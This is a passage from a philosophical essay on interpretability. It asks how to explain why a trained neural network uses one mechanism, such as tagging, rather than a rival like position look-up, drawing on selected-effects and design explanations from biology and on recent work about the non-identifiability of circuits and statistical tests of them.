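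Defenders of the comparison can look for the population inside the network. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) describes gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies weight patterns that reduce the error and diminishes others. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, says something similar about the image classifier AlexNet. Some pattern of activation in AlexNet will correlate with pictures of pandas, so weight combinations that lead from this pattern to the answer "panda" tend to survive training.

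A toy network shows what competition between parts could amount to. Suppose two paths lead from the input to the output. Path $i$ receives a signal $x_i$ and multiplies it by one weight and then by another. The product of the two weights is the path's strength, $s_i$, so the path contributes $s_i x_i$ to the output. Let $e$ be the error, meaning the target minus the output, and let the loss be $e^2/2$. If the two weights in each path start out equal and the steps are very small, gradient descent gives

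$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 2\,e\,x_i\,s_i$$

A path grows faster the larger the remaining error, the stronger its signal and the stronger the path already is. Now let $p_i$ be the path's share of the total strength, and write $g_i = 2 e x_i$ for its growth rate. Then

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = p_i\,(g_i - \bar{g})$$

where $\bar{g}$ is the average growth rate, weighted by the shares. Biologists know this as the replicator equation. They use it to describe how a type spreads through a population when it reproduces faster than average. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* also cites a proof that a learning model approaches replicator dynamics as its steps become very small.

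Suppose the target is 1, path A has a signal of 2, and path B has a signal of 1. Training until the error disappears gives these results:

| Starting strengths | A's contribution to the output | B's contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.01, B 0.01 | 93% | 7% |
| A missing, B 0.01 | none | 100% |
| A 0.001, B 0.2 | 5% | 95% |

When the two paths start out equal, B ends up doing very little, though it would have done the whole job without A. B stopped growing because A had already removed the error that B needed in order to grow. The paths therefore affect each other's chances, like synapses and unlike rocks, and seem to meet Garson's condition for a population. The argument doesn't require more than one network.

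When B starts out much stronger than A, the finished network relies almost entirely on B. B grew because it reduced the error, so it satisfies Wright's formula. But A grew at twice B's rate throughout training, and its share of the total strength rose from 0.5% to 2.3%. Training ended before A could catch up, so it would be a mistake to say that training selected B over A. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know how the two paths changed during training, as well as which one was stronger at the end.

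The analogy to reproduction depends on each path in the toy network having two weights. With only one, a path's growth would not depend on its existing strength, so the paths would still compete to remove the error, but nothing would correspond to reproduction. A path in the toy network also does the same thing throughout training and changes only in strength, whereas an attention head in a real network can come to do something entirely different. The head is there throughout training because engineers put it there, so what training retains must be a pattern of weights, and every step alters that pattern. Unlike a biologist counting which synapses are left, an interpretability researcher first has to decide how much a pattern can change and still be the same one.

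### Objections from the philosophy of function

García-Valdecasas and Deacon object to selected-effects theories in general. They argue that organisms do the work of staying alive and reproducing, while natural selection passively filters the results. Selection also requires more offspring or synapses than can survive, since otherwise there is nothing to filter. A theory that defines the heart's function by selection thus presupposes hearts that already pumped well enough to be selected. If those hearts got their function only from earlier selection, the theory leads to a regress.

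In a network, the random starting weights can provide the surplus. Among many heads, one may happen to copy earlier words slightly more than the rest, and gradient descent can strengthen that copying. Selection does not explain the initial copying. A selected-effects theorist can accept this and say that the copying was at first an effect without being a function, and became a function once it had helped keep the head's weights in place. This stops the regress, but it requires admitting that part of the explanation lies in the starting weights.

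The complaint about passivity applies less well to networks, because gradient descent builds mechanisms as well as preserving them. It computes a direction for every weight and moves the weight that way. This raises a different problem for the historical view, because Garson's theory requires discarded competitors, and the more directly gradient descent builds a mechanism, the less need there is for them. The general description of gradient descent doesn't settle whether a particular induction head grew at the expense of other heads or simply grew, so this has to be investigated for each head.

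García-Valdecasas and Deacon also argue that some versions of the theory can't separate what a trait was selected for from what came along with it. The red colour of heart muscle, for example, has been inherited along with the heart's pumping. Versions that count only what a trait was selected *for* avoid this problem. For networks, that means showing that the loss fell because the head copied words, not because of something else the same weights did. This matters more for networks than for hearts, because many heads and neurons do several unrelated things.

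Another abstract from the 2026 philosophy and psychology conference, *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, gives two reasons to doubt that training provides the kind of history that theories of representation require. First, networks don't undergo natural selection, and it is unclear whether their training counts as genuine learning, or at least the kind that can give internal states the function of representing something. Second, even if it does, training might select for features of human texts and photographs rather than features of the world. The second worry matters a good deal for a neuron in CLIP that supposedly represents phones, but hardly at all for the induction head, whose role is to copy a word from one place in a text to another.

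One could explain a component by its training history without calling that history "selection". Butlin discusses a theory by the philosopher Fred Dretske that relies on learning within one individual. For example, a bird that finds red pellets tasty learns to peck when it is in an internal state that correlates with red pellets, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. Butlin argues that AlexNet's panda pattern meets the same conditions, which he treats as a problem for Dretske's theory of agency, since AlexNet doesn't seem to be an agent. A training history can therefore explain why a connection formed without any population. But this kind of explanation doesn't compare the connection with alternatives, so it doesn't explain why that connection formed rather than another that would have produced the same answer.

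### What a training history can answer

Training history bears most directly on the training question, one of the three we can ask about tagging. Suppose checkpoints from a run show a weak tagging mechanism and a weak position look-up, and that look-up stops growing once tagging has removed most of the error on repeated names. This would be good evidence about why the network learned tagging rather than look-up, but an intervention would be better. Researchers could go back to an early checkpoint, disable tagging and see whether look-up takes over, as B does in the toy network when A is missing.

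If look-up never began to form, nothing competed with tagging, and selection can't explain why the network uses tagging. The record of that run shows only that look-up was absent. Other runs may help, because if look-up appeared in some of them, researchers could ask what was different about their starting weights. Saphra told Quanta Magazine that her group uses the random variation between runs to look for internal structures that go with particular behaviour across many starting points. But she says that researchers rarely have access to more than one run of a large model, and that even intermediate checkpoints are hard to get.

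Training history mostly can't explain why a network uses a component on a particular run. The same training produced the induction head and its backup, but that doesn't determine which of them supplies the answer on the text about Marta, which depends on the activations the text produces. Training history might still explain why the network has a backup.

The fact that a mechanism prevailed in training is poor evidence that it has an advantage over the alternatives. García-Valdecasas and Deacon point out that natural selection eliminates many traits that work, such as the simpler eyes that preceded image-forming ones. Likewise, a mechanism that lost out in training may have been only slightly worse, or only slower to develop. They also cite Arno Wouters's objection that biologists often call an explanation functional when it concerns what would happen to an organism without the trait, regardless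 of the trait's history. In the toy network, either path alone can bring the error on the training data to zero, and A only learns faster. On new inputs, the better path will be the one whose signal still correlates with the right answer, and the training run contains no information about which one that is.

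## The view that a component is used because it does better than its rivals

On the comparative view, a language model uses tagging because tagging predicts repeated names better than position look-up would, or does so with fewer resources. Arno Wouters, a philosopher of biology, has analyzed this kind of explanation in physiology, where researchers regularly explain a trait by showing that the animal would be worse off with a different one.

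### Roles and advantages

Wouters (2003), in *Four notions of biological function*, distinguishes four meanings of "function". The first is simply what an item does, as when a heart beats. The second, Cummins's sense, is the item's role in a larger capacity. The third, Millikan's sense, is the effect for which selection kept a trait. The fourth is biological advantage, the benefit to an organism of an item having one character rather than another.

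A heart's role is to pump blood, and we can describe this role without mentioning any alternative. Wouters (2012), in *Function, biological*, compares a heart with beating blood vessels as ways to move blood. A heart delivers oxygen faster, so the animal can be more active, which helps it catch prey and escape predators. Unlike its role, this advantage exists only relative to beating vessels, and only in environments with certain kinds of prey and predators.

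Some philosophers tried to define a part's function as whatever improves an organism's chances of survival. Critics objected that nobody can say how well an animal would do "without" a heart, because this leaves open what it would have instead. Wouters agrees that the question has no answer until we name the alternative, but thinks this is a problem only for those who want functions to be non-comparative. Similarly, how much an induction head helps a network depends on whether we imagine replacing it with nothing, its average output, or position look-up.

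### Why large animals need a circulation

Wouters's main example in *Explanation, functional* is the physiologist August Krogh's explanation of why many animals have a circulatory system. Oxygen can reach an animal's inner cells by diffusion, the random movement of molecules from where there are many to where there are few. Krogh calculated that diffusion is too slow to keep cells alive more than 0.5 mm from the outside. The summary of Wouters's dissertation (1999) gives 1 mm. The limit depends on how fast the tissue uses oxygen, so neither figure holds for every animal.

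We can see where such a limit comes from by considering a spherical animal. At a distance $\rho$ from the centre, the oxygen crossing each square centimetre has to supply all the tissue further in. If the tissue uses oxygen at a rate $C$, that comes to $C\rho/3$. A steeper fall in oxygen is needed to drive a larger flow, and adding up the fall from the surface to the centre gives

$$S = \frac{C r^2}{6K}$$

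Here $r$ is the animal's radius, $K$ measures how easily oxygen diffuses through its tissue, and $S$ is the oxygen pressure it needs at its surface. Beals, Gross and Harrell (1999), in *Oxygen Diffusion in Simple Organisms*, trace this relation to a 1928 paper by E. Newton Harvey and note that well-aerated water supplies only about 0.21 atmospheres of oxygen.

According to Washington State University's *How small does an organism have to be to rely on diffusion*, a sphere 1 mm wide with a low metabolic rate needs only 71% of the oxygen level in normal seawater. A sphere 1 cm wide would need 71 times the normal level, as the university calculates in *How about a spherical sea creature 1 cm wide?*. Making the animal ten times wider multiplies its requirement by a hundred. The two middle rows of this table follow from the same formula:

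| Animal | Oxygen needed, compared with normal seawater | Is diffusion enough? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm wide, low metabolic rate | 71% | Yes |
| 1 mm wide, twice that rate | 142% | No |
| 0.5 mm wide, twice that rate | 36% | Yes |
| 1 cm wide, low metabolic rate | 7,100% | No |

Flatworms and nematodes grow much longer than a millimetre without a circulatory system. MathBench's *Diffusion is efficient in small organisms, but not big ones* explains that such animals are large in only one or two dimensions, so gases can diffuse through a thin one. This fits Krogh's explanation, which depends on the distance to the inner cells rather than on total size.

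Wouters calls this a design explanation. Because of its size and level of activity, the animal would be less able to stay alive if diffusion alone replaced its circulation, but the replacement would matter little if the animal were small and inactive. Without the second claim, Krogh would have shown that a circulation is useful to large, active animals, but not that they need it because of their size and activity.

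Krogh's choice of diffusion as the rival limits what he explained. Insects distribute oxygen through small air tubes, and sponges use currents of water. An animal's size can explain why it has some form of transport rather than diffusion alone, but not why it has blood rather than air tubes. To explain that, we would need to compare blood with air tubes, and if the two did equally well, blood would have no advantage that could explain why the animal has it.

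### Comparison without history

A centimetre-wide sphere living on diffusion alone can't exist, and the comparison is meant to show this. Wouters's rivals therefore need not have existed, unlike Garson's, which must have competed within a real population. Krogh's calculation would hold just as well for an animal with a completely different evolutionary history.

For the same reason, Wouters denies that a design explanation tells us how a trait came about. He argues that causal relations determine what happens, while relations like the one between size and circulation determine which combinations of traits can exist. To claim that selection favoured circulation because of this advantage, biologists would also need evidence about which variants occurred in the population, whether animals inherited the difference, and whether selection took place.

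Design explanations vary in strength. Snakes follow a scent trail by comparing the chemicals at two points, and Kurt Schwenk argued that their tongues are forked so that they can sample both points at once. Wouters uses the term "requirement claim" for the claim that a snake needs a forked tongue to do this. The claim that a deeply forked tongue works better than a slightly forked one is an optimality claim, which means only that the deeply forked tongue is the best of the alternatives considered.

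Most claims about components will be optimality claims, because a network with a worse mechanism usually still works, with a somewhat higher loss. Such claims are harder to establish than claims that the alternative would fail. Krogh needed only a rough calculation to show that diffusion can't supply a large animal with oxygen, because the shortfall is so large. But if tagging beats position look-up by 2%, a small mistake in setting up the comparison could reverse the result.

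### Efficient coding in the brain

Neuroscientists ask the same kind of question about nerve cells. According to the efficient coding hypothesis, neurons convey as much information about the environment as their limited resources allow. For example, many neurons in the visual cortex divide their response by the summed activity of their neighbours, a process called normalisation. A neuron that responds strongly to a vertical bar therefore responds less when a horizontal bar crosses the vertical one.

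Neurons in different parts of the brain may perform this division with different biological machinery. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that describing the machinery therefore doesn't explain why the same calculation turns up so often. An efficient-coding explanation is based on what the calculation achieves. Neighbouring neurons often respond to the same features of a scene, and normalisation can reduce the resulting repetition in their output.

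Wajnerman Paz (2017) describes these explanations as a form of the optimality explanations common in biology, and argues that they are compatible with a mechanistic account of the brain. Optimality and mechanistic explanations answer different questions, but judging how economical a code is requires knowing what resources it uses, and that depends on the mechanism that runs it.

Pillow's group at Princeton defines an efficient code by four things: how often each stimulus occurs, how neurons encode stimuli, a limit on neural resources, and a loss function that measures how bad each error is. If any of these changes, a different code may be best. The 2018 paper *Adaptive coding for dynamic sensory inference* compares three encoding schemes in one simple model environment. Each scheme saves metabolic energy in a different way, and the paper weighs these savings against errors in estimating what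 matters for behaviour.

One can also optimise by training a network. In *Using artificial neural networks to ask ‘why’ questions of minds and brains*, Kanwisher, Khosla and Dobs propose training networks for a task and checking whether they develop the features that brains have. For example, people are unusually bad at recognising upside-down faces. If networks trained on faces shared this weakness and networks trained on other objects did not, the weakness would probably result from becoming good at recognising upright faces.

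In *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Thompson reports a common complaint that modelling the brain with a neural network replaces one black box with another. The complaint matters less here, because researchers can compare the results of training on two tasks without knowing how either network works inside. But the foil in this method is another task, so the comparison could explain why a system has trouble with inverted faces without explaining why it uses one face-recognising mechanism rather than another.

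### Stating the standard

For a mechanism $m$ that does a particular job, we can combine performance and cost into one score, where lower is better:

$$J(m) = \text{loss}(m) + \beta \cdot \text{cost}(m)$$

The loss is the average loss of a network that contains $m$, on a stated set of inputs. The cost is whatever $m$ uses up, such as the sum of its squared weights or the number of heads it occupies. The number $\beta$ says how much extra loss is worth accepting to save one unit of cost. To claim that a network uses mechanism $C$ because it is better than rival $R$, we need two things:

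- $J(C) < J(R)$ under stated constraints, and
- a reason why training tracks $J$, meaning that it tends to produce mechanisms with lower scores.

The constraints include the network's architecture, its training data, and what happens to the other components when $R$ replaces $C$. If researchers insert position look-up into a trained model without changing anything else, the model will probably do badly, because its later layers have adapted to the output of tagging. The comparison is fairer if the rest of the network can adapt to each mechanism.

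Suppose, with invented figures, that tagging has a loss of 0.20 and a cost of 50, while position look-up has a loss of 0.26 and a cost of 30. Tagging predicts better and look-up is cheaper, so the ranking depends on $\beta$. The scores are equal when

$$\beta = \frac{0.26 - 0.20}{50 - 30} = 0.003$$

Tagging does better than look-up when $\beta$ is below 0.003, and worse when it is above. Anyone who can choose $\beta$ after seeing which mechanism the network learned can therefore make either one look better. The value of $\beta$ should instead come from the training setup, for example the strength of the penalty on large weights.

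### Why training has to track the score

The toy network with two paths shows what goes wrong without the second requirement. Either path can reach the target alone, but A has twice the signal, so it needs a strength of 0.5, while B needs 1. If the penalty is the sum of a path's two squared weights, it is 1 for A and 2 for B, so A has the better score for any small $\beta$ above zero.

Yet the network ended up relying on B when B started out much stronger. The loss didn't include the cost, so once the error was gone, gradient descent had no reason to replace B with something cheaper. If engineers add $\beta$ times the cost to the loss, each path's strength changes according to

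$$\frac{ds_i}{dt} = 2 s_i \,(e\,x_i - 2\beta)$$

where $e$ is again the error and $x_i$ the signal. B now stops growing when the error has fallen to $2\beta$. At that point A is still growing, because its signal is twice as strong. As A grows, it reduces the error further, B starts to shrink, and A takes over. With $\beta$ at 0.001 this takes hundreds of times as long as B took to learn the task, so a shorter run would still end with B in charge. If A's weights start at exactly zero, A never grows at all.

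A scores better in all these cases, but the network ends up using it only if the penalty is present, training lasts long enough and A starts with some strength. Researchers have proposed a related explanation of grokking, in which a network that has memorised its training examples switches much later to a general solution.

Training can favor saving some resources but not others. A transformer normally runs all its heads on every input, so the electricity a head uses doesn't lead gradient descent to do without it. But a layer has a fixed number of neurons, so using fewer for one feature leaves more for others. Olah and colleagues suggest that InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over dog neurons to save space. Training could favor this through the ordinary loss, because a freed neuron can reduce errors elsewhere.

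If the first requirement holds and the second fails, the comparison still answers the advantage question. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to build a better network, but it doesn't explain why this network uses the component, any more than Krogh's calculation explains how circulation evolved.

### Gould and Lewontin's objection

Biologists have long argued about explanations of this kind. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), Gould and Lewontin criticised colleagues who divided an organism into traits and explained each as the best solution to some problem. When one explanation failed, these biologists tried another, or called a trait that was plainly not the best a compromise between competing demands. Almost nothing could therefore persuade them that a trait had no adaptive explanation.

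The title refers to the tapering triangular spaces between the arches under the dome of St Mark's in Venice. Setting a dome on round arches always creates such spaces, so the architects didn't design them for the mosaics they hold, even though the mosaics fit so well that one might think so. Gould and Lewontin made a similar point about the tiny front legs of *Tyrannosaurus*. The animal may well have used them, but that wouldn't explain why they were small. Their size could have been a side effect of the growth of its head and hind legs.

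Researchers can easily construct such stories with the score $J$. They can choose a weak rival, pick a cost measure that happens to favour their preferred mechanism, or adjust $\beta$. Even an honest comparison may be irrelevant if the architecture made the component unavoidable or if the rival could not have formed.

A single component may also be the wrong thing to compare. Młynarski's *Origins and objectives of computational diversity in sensory populations* reviews theories of why neighbouring neurons in the retina can process identical stimuli quite differently. An individual neuron might look worse than its neighbour and still be useful because the two differ. The right comparison would then be with a retina whose neurons were all alike. Researchers who compare attention heads one at a time could miss this kind of usefulness too.

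### Naming, building and reversing

Defenders of the comparative view can answer much of this by naming the rivals, the cost and the value of $\beta$ before they look at the trained network, so that they can't adjust them to fit. *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems* (Młynarski, 2021) develops tests of whether data are consistent with a proposed theory of what a neural system optimises, and ways to measure how close the system comes to the optimum. Such tests can show that a claim of optimality is wrong, but not that optimisation produced a match, since a by-product may happen to lie near the optimum.

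Interpretability researchers can also build the rivals. Wouters considers the presence of a trait in all the animals with a certain need to be only weak evidence. Stronger evidence comes from producing organisms that differ only in that trait, and from changing the conditions to check that they create the need. Genetic engineering has made this easier, but nobody can breed a large mammal that lives by diffusion. Rivals are easier to build in neural networks, where researchers can set weights by hand, as Olah and colleagues did for curve detectors, or train a network under restrictions that prevent the original mechanism from forming.

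The most demanding test is to predict when the ranking will reverse. Krogh's explanation implies that a circulation stops mattering below a certain body size, which can be roughly estimated. Suppose researchers think that tagging works better than position look-up because look-up has to represent positions exactly, and this gets harder as texts get longer. They could build both mechanisms, measure their scores at several lengths, and predict the length below which look-up should do better. Then they could train new networks on texts shorter and longer than the predicted length to see which mechanism they use.

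If the measured scores don't reverse, the researchers were wrong about why tagging is better. If the scores reverse but the new networks learn tagging at every length, tagging's advantage on long texts is real but doesn't explain why networks learn it. The reason may be the starting weights, or how easily gradient descent can reach each mechanism. If the networks switch close to the predicted length, both requirements have good support, although the change in length might also have affected training in some other way.

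Even then, the researchers have shown only that tagging does better than position look-up. A third mechanism that nobody thought of might have a lower score than both, and explaining why the network doesn't use it would take another comparison.

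## The view that rival explanations, not rival mechanisms, should be compared

Comparing tagging with position look-up assumes that the network uses tagging. If the network uses position look-up instead, the advantages of tagging explain nothing about it. Some researchers therefore want to compare explanations of the trained network before comparing mechanisms.

Whether a network uses tagging or position look-up is a different question from why it uses tagging instead of look-up, and the two need different evidence. Researchers can answer the first by experimenting on the trained network. For example, they could replace the tag "after Marta" at the position of "Kowalski" and see whether the network still predicts the surname. It should fail if it uses tagging, and succeed if it uses position look-up, which doesn't need the tag. To answer the second question, they have to study the training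 run or build a network that uses look-up. Tagging and look-up are rival explanations in the first question, because both are accounts of what this network does. In the second, they are rival mechanisms, because we already know that the network uses tagging and are asking why it doesn't use look-up.

Researchers often don't compare rival explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) quote well-known papers that aim to "discover the circuit" or "uncover the circuit" behind a behaviour, as if there could be only one. They call an explanation "identifiable", a term from statistics, when it is the only one that meets the usual standards, and they test whether this ever happens.

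### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

They trained small networks on logical functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Their first example had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so a computer could go through every possible circuit. An explanation consisted of a circuit and an interpretation of which logical operation each neuron in the circuit performs.

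Researchers can look for the circuit first. Méloux and colleagues ran every circuit without the rest of the network and found that 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logical operations that matched each neuron's activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

A circuit from another of their XOR networks, with 24 valid interpretations, shows how the same activations can support conflicting accounts. Call the two neurons in its second layer P and Q. To treat a neuron as a logical operation, one has to choose a cut-off above which it counts as "on", and each neuron allows two:

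| Neuron | Cut-off | The neuron is on when |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.151 | the inputs are equal |
| P | 0.397 | both inputs are 1 |
| Q | 0.777 | at least one input is 0 |
| Q | 0.987 | exactly one input is 1 |

In one valid interpretation, P is on when the inputs are equal, and the output neuron reverses P and does not depend on Q. In another, Q is on when exactly one input is 1, and the output neuron copies Q and does not depend on P. Both give the right answer for all four possible inputs, but they differ on which neuron determines it. An obvious test would be to change P's activation while leaving Q alone, but the standard that produced the 24 interpretations only requires them to fit the activations that normally occur.

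Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, which does involve interventions. They patch the activations that supposedly stand for some step of the algorithm from one run into another, and make the same swap in the algorithm. If the outputs agree for every pair of inputs, the algorithm passes. For the first network, Méloux and colleagues tried two ways of computing XOR:

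- (A or B) and not (A and B)
- (A and not B) or (B and not A)

Both passed. Between them, they fitted the network in 159 different ways.

Some of the explanations that pass differ very little. In the network with neurons P and Q, 4 of 56 XOR formulas passed, but two of the four can use the same pair of neurons and differ only in which state of each neuron counts as 1. Counting these two as separate explanations seems too strict. The disagreement over P and Q is more serious because it concerns what causes the output. The disagreement between the two ways of computing XOR is also more serious.

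As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpreted circuit, and fewer than 2% had exactly one way of fitting an algorithm. The circuit counts are lower bounds because they exclude circuits that used most of the network.

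Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but there was no noticeable further drop beyond four functions. Training with noisy inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but increased the total number of interpretations from about 107,000 to 285,000.

XOR has only four possible inputs, so it may be unusually easy to find explanations that fit. An account of a language model's induction head has to hold across far more varied text and can fail in many more ways, but a language model also has far more parts from which to build an explanation. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why, which seems fair, but those layers were as small as the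 earlier networks, so the result doesn't show whether the problem persists in large networks such as language models.

### Stricter tests for the same circuits

If many circuits pass the usual tests, stricter tests might separate them. A 2026 series of posts called "Which Circuit is it?" tried this on an XOR network with two hidden layers of two neurons. Several circuits computed XOR perfectly, and two of them, numbered 34 and 44, remained close rivals. Adding noise to the inputs, or making them much larger than in training, didn't clearly favor either circuit. Changing the activations of individual neurons slightly favored circuit 34.

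The fourth post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, uses a form of activation patching that treats the whole circuit as one component and everything else in the network as its surroundings. It takes one run on the original input and another on a changed input, then exchanges either the circuit or the surroundings between the runs. This gives four questions:

- Does the original circuit restore the original answer in changed surroundings?
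- Does a changed circuit destroy the answer in the original surroundings?
- Do the original surroundings restore the answer around a changed circuit?
- Do changed surroundings destroy the answer around the original circuit?

A good explanation should get a yes to the first two questions and a no to the others. Several circuits scored perfectly on the questions about exchanging the circuit. They differed only on the questions about exchanging the surroundings, and circuit 34 scored highest on both. A circuit can therefore look ideal when researchers test only the circuit, even though parts outside it also affect the network's answer.

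Circuit 34, however, was a group of circuits with the same neurons but different connections, and the leading versions all got identical scores. The tests had identified the neurons but not how they work together, which on Craver's account is an essential part of describing a mechanism. This is only one network with one function, so it isn't enough to conclude that such tests can never identify the connections. It does show that failing to find a unique explanation with one set of tests doesn't mean that no test can reduce the number of candidates.

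### Explanations of networks that learned nothing

Some methods also produce explanations where there is nothing to explain. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The scanner measures so many places that some will match by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

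Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, collect similar cases from research on neural networks. Some researchers had trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights and obtained features that looked interpretable. Another group had proved that existing methods for matching algorithms to networks can, in general, also find algorithms in random networks. Méloux and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which they gave 300 film reviews to a random version of the language model BERT and trained a probe on its activations that predicted better than chance whether each review was positive.

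Random weights scramble the words of a review but preserve information about them, so a probe can still learn that some patterns go with "wonderful" and others with "boring". The probe's success therefore doesn't show that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

The remedy they propose is to apply the same method to random versions of the network and see whether the trained one does better. If $B$ is the number of random networks and $k$ is how many of them do at least as well as the trained one, then

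$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

A small $p$ means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, as in their experiments, the smallest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all 20 for $p$ to fall below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Many apparent discoveries disappeared in the comparison with random networks. The probe could judge reviews better than chance from every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer was reliably better than the random networks, although the later layers showed a rising advantage. For parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers were reliably better than the random networks. In a third experiment, probes decoded the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia, a small language model. Much of this information was already in the vectors for the place names before further processing, but the final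 layers still did clearly better than random ones.

These experiments concern probes, so they don't show how often circuits would fail such a test. A random network is also an easy rival to beat, and the paper itself calls the test a very low bar. If the real induction head copies surnames better than a random one, training made a difference, but the head could still work by tagging or by position look-up.

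Its more ambitious proposal is to treat explanations like hypotheses in statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that researchers should test their findings against meaningful alternatives and report how uncertain they are. Before starting, they should settle three things: which questions about the network an explanation has to answer, which explanations they will consider, and how to measure errors. The score of an explanation $e$ is then its average error,

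$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[D\big(a(q),\, \hat{a}_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question, $a(q)$ is the network's actual behaviour, $\hat{a}_e(q)$ is the behaviour that $e$ predicts, and $D$ measures how far apart they are. If exactly one explanation has the lowest score, the questions are good enough to identify it.

The comparison depends on the choice of questions. Suppose every question asks which word the model predicts after some text with a repeated name. Tagging and position look-up both answer all of these correctly, so both score zero, and more text of this kind would never separate them. Suppose instead that one question in ten asks what happens when researchers replace the tag at "Kowalski". If the network uses tagging, look-up gets these questions wrong and its score rises to 0.1, while tagging stays at zero.

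### How published circuits did

Statistical tests of this kind already existed for circuits. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, applied three strict ones to six circuits from earlier research:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit alone should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the other way round.
- Independence: once researchers remove the circuit, how well the rest does on an example should be unrelated to how well the full model does on it.
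- Minimality: removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing a connection from a random path that researchers have added to it.

Programmers had written two of the six circuits into their models by hand, so researchers already knew how those two worked. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained transformers. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, as in the example of Marta Kowalski. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The indirect-object circuit completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to". The greater-than circuit predicts that a war that began in 1973 ended in a later year.

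| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-written circuits | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | failed | passed | passed |
| Docstring | failed | failed | passed |
| Indirect object | failed | failed | failed |
| Greater-than | failed | failed | failed |

Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it looks. A circuit passes either test if no significant departure from the ideal is found, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real departure. The induction and docstring circuits also came from very small models, whereas the two circuits that failed every test came from GPT-2 small.

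The circuits had some value despite these failures. Shi and colleagues found that the indirect-object and greater-than circuits matched GPT-2's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model. But both included many unnecessary connections. The researchers could remove about half of the connections in the greater-than circuit and about a fifth of those in the indirect-object circuit without making either less faithful.

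All these tests check which parts belong to the circuit, not what the parts do. If someone described the induction circuit as position look-up, the test results would be the same. The tests also don't compare the circuit with another that a researcher has seriously proposed for the same task. Méloux and colleagues have since shown how many serious candidates there can be in a tiny network, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has extended the idea of a statistical test from circuits to other kinds of explanation.

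### Choosing between explanations that fit

When several explanations fit the evidence, we can prefer the simplest. Méloux and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether we should reject an entirely different explanation just because it needs one more neuron.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a wider set of criteria in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025). They collect explanatory virtues, the qualities that make an explanation good, from four traditions in the philosophy of science:

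- On the Bayesian approach, a good explanation makes the observations probable and was reasonably plausible beforehand.
- Thomas Kuhn valued accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness.
- For the physicist David Deutsch, a good explanation is hard to vary, which means that changing its details would stop it from accounting for the evidence.
- On the nomological approach, explanations should appeal to general laws.

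An especially useful way to compare these explanations is by how hard they are to vary. The explanation that the output neuron copies Q is easy to vary, because saying that it reverses P instead also fits all the activations. The tagging explanation is harder to vary once researchers have patched the surname and corrupted the tags. For example, if the tag marked the word after instead of the word before, the induction head would copy the wrong word.

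But the virtues sometimes conflict. An account of a single head might predict its behaviour more accurately than a general account of induction heads, which has greater scope. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves call for a clearer definition of simplicity. Gradient descent also need not produce mechanisms that people find simple, as the network that did modular addition with Fourier transforms shows. These criteria can justify studying one explanation first, but an experiment for which two explanations predict different results is better evidence than any virtue.

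Researchers can design such an experiment only if the explanations are specific enough. Mace found that in neuroscience, candidate functions are often too loosely constrained for researchers to tell them apart. Interpretability has the same problem if researchers say only that a head "handles repetition", which is true whether the head copies a surname, copies a position, or just signals that a word has occurred before. Researchers must specify what the head reads and writes before any result can support one of these explanations over the others.

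### What is left once the mechanism is known

If researchers do all this and every explanation except tagging fails, they know that this network uses tagging and not position look-up. They still haven't explained why it didn't learn look-up.

The hand-written circuits passed all three tests, and nobody needs to compare explanations of them because the program that produced their weights is available. But the tests don't reveal that the circuits are in their models because a programmer chose them. Even a completely successful comparison of explanations therefore can't replace a comparison of mechanisms.

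Defenders of the view can reply that we shouldn't expect one correct explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic position on which several explanations can be acceptable if each lets us predict or control the network. They mention classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions, so physicists use whichever is more convenient.

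Tagging and look-up imply different results when researchers replace the tag, so they aren't related in this way. If they were, asking why the network has one and not the other would make no sense, because no fact about the network would correspond to the difference. An engineer who only wants to know how often the model gets names right may reasonably accept either account, but one who wants to edit the mechanism needs to know which is correct.

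The pragmatic position is more convincing about finer differences. In the network with neurons P and Q, the operation "A or B" could be in either of two first-layer neurons. If tagging were similarly ambiguous, researchers might never settle which of two heads writes the tag. They could still ask why the network uses tagging and not look-up, because it uses tagging on both accounts. Before comparing two mechanisms, they need to rule out only the explanations in which the network uses the rival mechanism.

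## Whether removing a component shows what would happen without it

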